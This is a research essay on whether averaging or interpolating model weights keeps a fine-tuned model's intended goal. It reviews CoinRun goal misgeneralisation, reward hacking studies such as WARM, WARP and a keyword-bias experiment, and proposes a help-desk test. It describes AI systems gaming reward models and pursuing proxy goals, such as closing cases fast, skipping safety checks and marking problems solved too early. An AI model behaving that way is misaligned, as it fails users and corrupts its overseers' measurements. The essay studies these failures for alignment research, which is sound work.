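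A fair test would apply each method to the same starting model and training data, choose α and the penalty strength on the same validation questions, and compare the full trade-off curves. Arithmetic with swapped symbols would be a useful task to include, because the KL penalty prevented the model from learning it at all, whereas interpolation starts with a model that has already learned it. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that an ensemble of a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version kept general knowledge and beat the fine-tuned model even on the domain it was fine-tuned on, which gives some reason to expect the skill to survive interpolation. But with swapped symbols the two models give conflicting answers, and their average might follow either one.

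## Has averaging been tested on goals?

Most tests of averaged language models count refusals or use another language model to judge the tone of the answers. These measures reveal little about a model's goal, because very different goals can lead to the same refusals and the same tone.

Suppose a model aims either to protect people or to avoid complaints, and would refuse a harmful request with probability 0.95 under the first aim and 0.90 under the second. One refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the first aim by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and twenty refusals multiply them by only about 3. The aims conflict when a customer will be angry to hear that a favourite product is dangerous. If the model would warn the customer with probability 0.9 under the first aim and 0.1 under the second, a single warning multiplies the odds by 9.

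Tone is also poor evidence of a model's goals. A model can answer complaints politely while closing every case as fast as possible, and a model that talks about ruling the world may only be imitating a villain.

A test of goals needs situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. The model must be able to carry out both, since otherwise we can't tell a different goal from a lack of skill. The test also needs a baseline, because a model may take the intended action by chance.

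### The CoinRun test

The standard example of such a test is from 2021 and uses small game-playing networks. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play from screen pixels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. A program generates new levels, so agents can't succeed by memorising moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place the agent could reach.

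The study separated failures of skill, where an agent died or got stuck, from cases where an agent missed the coin but still reached the end, which showed that it had kept its skill but pursued a different goal. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible one. Their agents touched the coin slightly more often than this baseline, which might mean that the coin attracted them a little. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage of this kind may instead arise because trained agents are better at avoiding monsters and lava.

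"Run to the end" could describe two proxies, moving right or moving to the wall. To separate them, the researchers let agents pass through the wall, and the agents kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached it. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the part that chose the agent's moves.

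An agent can also keep pursuing a proxy goal when some of the data contradict it. In a maze game, agents learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, earned rewards only for the chests, and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they were given twice as many keys as chests, they usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though they needed only half of them.

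Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralisation formally. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the goal-based explanation predicts its path better. They scored both kinds of explanation on paths on a small grid. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

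| Path | Goal-based (−log probability) | Device (−log probability) | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Agent finds the target from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the stuck agent from the others, but the agent with the wrong goal looks as goal-directed as the one with the right goal, and only the reward distinguishes those two. The method also requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the researchers say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For a language model, the practical version is to design a conflict between goals by hand and count the model's choices.

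Later work on CoinRun was mostly about preventing the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* reports that an agent called ACE, which kept learning on the test levels without reward information, pursued the coin.

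None of these experiments averaged the agents. The original failure was consistent across random seeds, so under the variance account it is nearly all bias, which averaging would not reduce.

### Averaging reward models

The closest evidence on averaging and proxies comes from attempts to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model exploits its reward model's mistakes. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model on the same preferences between summaries, varying the data order, learning rate and other settings. They averaged the weights and used the resulting reward model to train a language model to write summaries.

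A larger reward model that had played no part in the training scored the summaries to detect reward hacking. When a single reward model guided the training, this control score rose and then collapsed. With an average of six, it reached a higher peak and collapsed later, and an average of ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. The language model trained with the six-model average beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. An AI labeller of the same kind that had produced the training preferences judged those comparisons, so exploiting a bias in the labeller would have counted as success.

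Ramé and colleagues extend the feature account to many runs. If each run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the outputs of very many runs gives the feature a strength of p, and averaging their weights gives it a strength of p². Suppose nine runs in ten learn to reward accuracy and three in ten learn to reward bullet points. Accuracy is then 3 times as strong as bullet points in the averaged outputs and 9 times as strong in the averaged weights. But if nine in ten learn to reward length and only half learn to reward accuracy, length is 1.8 times as strong as accuracy in the averaged outputs and about 3.2 times as strong in the averaged weights.

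Their experiments support the favourable half of this prediction. The researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, and each run memorises these errors in its own way. The weight average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. The researchers also concede the unfavourable half, and expect that if all the reward models rely mainly on length, their average will too.

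In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a bias that the training preferences consistently favoured. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer mentioning "AI" or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs could not separate the effect of quality from that of the keyword.

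The researchers then gave the reward model pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the keyword. It scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of cases, whereas GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without it. In this small conflict test, the reward model followed the proxy.

Reinforcement learning with that reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. The share also reached 100% with a WARM average, and it rose much faster than with InfoRM and RRM, two other methods designed to resist reward hacking, which held it to at most 59% and 67%. But after WARM training, the model's answers beat those of the model before training over 90% of the time, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. WARM improved quality and increased use of the keyword together, as the p² argument implies when every run learns both.

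Interpolating a reward model back towards its starting weights hasn't worked well either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tried it on reward models tested on a different kind of preference from the one they learned. With a Llama model and one dataset, α = 0.75 gave a partial improvement, but smaller values lowered performance on both kinds of preference. The losses were larger in the other two settings. A reward model's starting weights have not yet been trained to score answers, so interpolating towards them can't restore an earlier ability to do so.

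All these studies average the judge. They support the claim that averaging removes errors specific to one run and keeps shared ones, but they provide little evidence about the goals of an averaged language model.

### Averaging trained language models

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) applied averaging to the language models that learn from the reward. They trained two copies of Gemma 7B to maximise the same reward, varying only the order of the prompts. A KL penalty kept each copy close to a running average of its own earlier weights. They merged the copies by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), then interpolated the result back towards the starting model, usually with α = 0.3. They repeated this several times, each time starting from the last result.

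The two copies' weight changes were almost at right angles to each other. The plain mean of two equally long changes at right angles is about 71% (1/√2) as long as either one, so plain averaging also moves the model partway back to its starting point. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) keeps the full length. In these experiments, SLERP gave higher reward than either copy, while the plainly averaged model's outputs stayed closer to the starting model's.

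The copies' weight changes were at right angles, even though they had trained on the same reward and merging them raised that reward. The angle between two models' weight changes is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a goal.

At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the interpolated models earned more reward than the single copies did at any stage of training. Training for longer and then interpolating back did better than stopping earlier. This goes against the fourth-power law's prediction that early stopping should do less damage, but the comparison is imperfect because the interpolated model came from two copies instead of one, and the researchers measured closeness by outputs instead of weights.

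Preference ratings from humans or AI also improved, as did benchmark scores. On school mathematics, for example, the model scored 66.8%, against 55.6% for the latest official Gemma 7B. The preference ratings stopped improving after three rounds.

None of this shows which goal the averaged model pursued. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available, so they had no better one to check for reward hacking, and they note that its scores become unreliable far from the starting model. A model that had learned to exploit the reward could therefore look better on their main graph. To detect this, they would have needed prompts where the answer with the highest reward is not the best answer.

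### Mixing models trained for different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) came closer to mixing goals in *Rewarded soups* by averaging models that had each learned from a different reward. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B to write summaries that scored well on completeness and another to write summaries that scored well on factual accuracy. Interpolating between the two copies' weights gave models that traded one score for the other, with better combinations of scores than those on a straight line between the two copies' results.

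The alternative to interpolation is to train a new model for each desired balance of the rewards. Interpolation needed two training runs and came close to separate training on a measure of the gap to an ideal trade-off, where lower is better. On news summaries, interpolation scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

One proof covers models made by interpolating between the weights of copies trained on different rewards. If these models give the best possible trade-offs, then for any weighted mix of the training rewards, one of them is optimal. This guarantee doesn't cover a goal outside that mix. If one copy learns to write long answers and the other learns to write polite ones, no mix of the two is guaranteed to give accurate answers. For narrow fine-tuning, the result suggests that a model halfway between an intended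 goal and a proxy would compromise between them, provided that developers could train each with its own reward. Developers can't do this when the training data don't distinguish the goal from the proxy.

Merging has compared less well with separate training in later work. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) merged models trained for different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared each merged model with one trained directly for the same target balance. The merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.14 points on average, while the nearest model from a fine grid differed by 1.69. But merging wasn't consistently closer at individual targets, neither approach reliably reproduced the directly trained model, and the results came from one random seed.

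*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) mixes two models that generate traffic scenarios, one trained to make them challenging and the other realistic. It argues that mixing weights should beat mixing outputs if the reward is smooth and concave between the two models. A loss barrier would break that assumption. These studies measure the rewards the models were trained on, and none tests what a model does when its training left the goal ambiguous.

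### The search for a direct test

A search of arXiv for papers since January 2025 found no experiment that interpolated weights and measured whether a language model or an agent kept its goal. The search didn't cover the wider web, forums or news, or look separately for interpolation of emergently misaligned models, so it may have missed one.

The nearest result with an agent concerns robot arms. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), the researchers trained small adapters to change how high a simulated arm carries objects, then varied α from 0 to 1. Each evaluation covered ten tasks with 50 starting positions each. They recorded success on tasks outside the training set and used one of these, putting a bowl on a stove, to test whether the new carrying height spread. The design is useful because it measures the learned behaviour, its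 spread and the agent's remaining ability separately. But the task involves no conflict between goals, because an arm can carry the bowl high and still put it on the stove.

Two other papers use interpolation to measure what a model loses in fine-tuning. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) tests whether a fine-tuned model has moved further from its starting weights than its new skill required. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on one collection of bird photographs. At α = 0.5, one score on a different bird collection recovered from 71.6 to 82.3, while the same score on the training task stayed at about 91. That result came from a single seed, and both papers measure skills rather than goals.

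### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The models needed for a direct test are easy to train. The starting model would be an aligned language model that acts as an agent in a simulated help desk. Fine-tuning would teach it a new skill, such as an unfamiliar set of refund rules, using cases where the option that best serves the customer also closes the case fastest. The test cases would put these two goals in conflict by offering a slow option that serves the customer, a fast option that doesn't, and a slow option that doesn't. Choosing the third option would be a sign of confusion, which would look like a preference if there were only two options.

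Before fine-tuning, the researchers should check that the starting model usually picks the slow option in conflict cases, since otherwise it has no intended goal to keep. After fine-tuning and after every merge, they should tell the model to choose the slow option in some cases and the fast one in others. If it can't follow both instructions, it has failed for lack of skill. Some conflict cases should also separate similar proxies, as the wall test did. For example, if the fastest option usually needs the shortest reply, it should need a long reply in a few cases.

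Fifty fine-tuning runs with different seeds would estimate q, the share of runs that learn the proxy, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points when q is one half. With a small model, this would take modest compute. The experiment should include several versions of the data that make the proxy easier or harder to notice, because the accounts differ most at intermediate values of q. It would also be useful to learn that an aligned model nearly always keeps its goal on ambiguous data, since there would then be nothing for averaging to repair.

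They would then compare five treatments:

- interpolation with the starting model, in small steps of α
- the mean of several fine-tuned models' weights
- averages of the same models' outputs, with the same proportions
- early stopping
- fine-tuning with a KL penalty on separate general prompts

The experiment should compare the treatments at equal skill on the refund rules. Every setting should be chosen using cases where the goal and the proxy don't conflict, because a developer who doesn't know the proxy would have no conflict cases to use. Another set of runs should include conflict cases in 2% of the training data, as in the CoinRun experiments. If the models from those runs keep the intended goal and the averaged models don't, developers should focus on the data.

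The accounts disagree most about how averaging weights compares with averaging outputs. In the earlier case, a proxy has twice the effect of the intended goal in the models that learned it and none in the rest. When outputs are averaged, the proxy determines the choice once α exceeds 0.5. When weights are averaged, the feature account predicts that it does so only once α exceeds 0.71. The same arithmetic applies to the mean of many fine-tuned models, with q in place of α.

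| Treatment | Variance account | Feature account | Geometric account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.6 | Weights and outputs both give the proxy | Weights give the intended action, outputs the proxy | Skill survives if the line is flat |
| Mean of many runs, q = 0.6 | Weights and outputs both give the proxy | Weights give the intended action, outputs the proxy | Skill survives if the lines are flat |
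| Mean of many runs, q = 1 | Proxy | Proxy | Skill survives if the lines are flat |
| Early stopping or KL penalty | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Same as interpolation at equal distance, if closeness is what protects a goal |

The cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.71 depend on the assumed strength of the proxy, which the researchers won't know. They can measure the α at which the averaged outputs switch to the proxy and check whether the averaged weights switch at a higher α. A real network would probably fall between the two predictions.

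The geometric account does not predict which goal an average of two models will follow when the loss stays flat between them. If the loss rises between them, the account predicts that averages near the middle will choose the third option more often and fail the instructed cases. If the averages instead keep following both instructions while their free choices shift, averaging has changed the goal without affecting the skill.

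A test with one choice per case still couldn't distinguish a model that pursues a goal from one that has learned a single habit. Longer cases would help if they also let the agent skip a safety check, send a stock reply or mark a problem as solved too early. A model that aims to close cases fast should do each of these whenever it saves time, and only then. If averaging removes the stock replies but leaves the skipped checks, it has changed a habit, and the proxy goal may remain.
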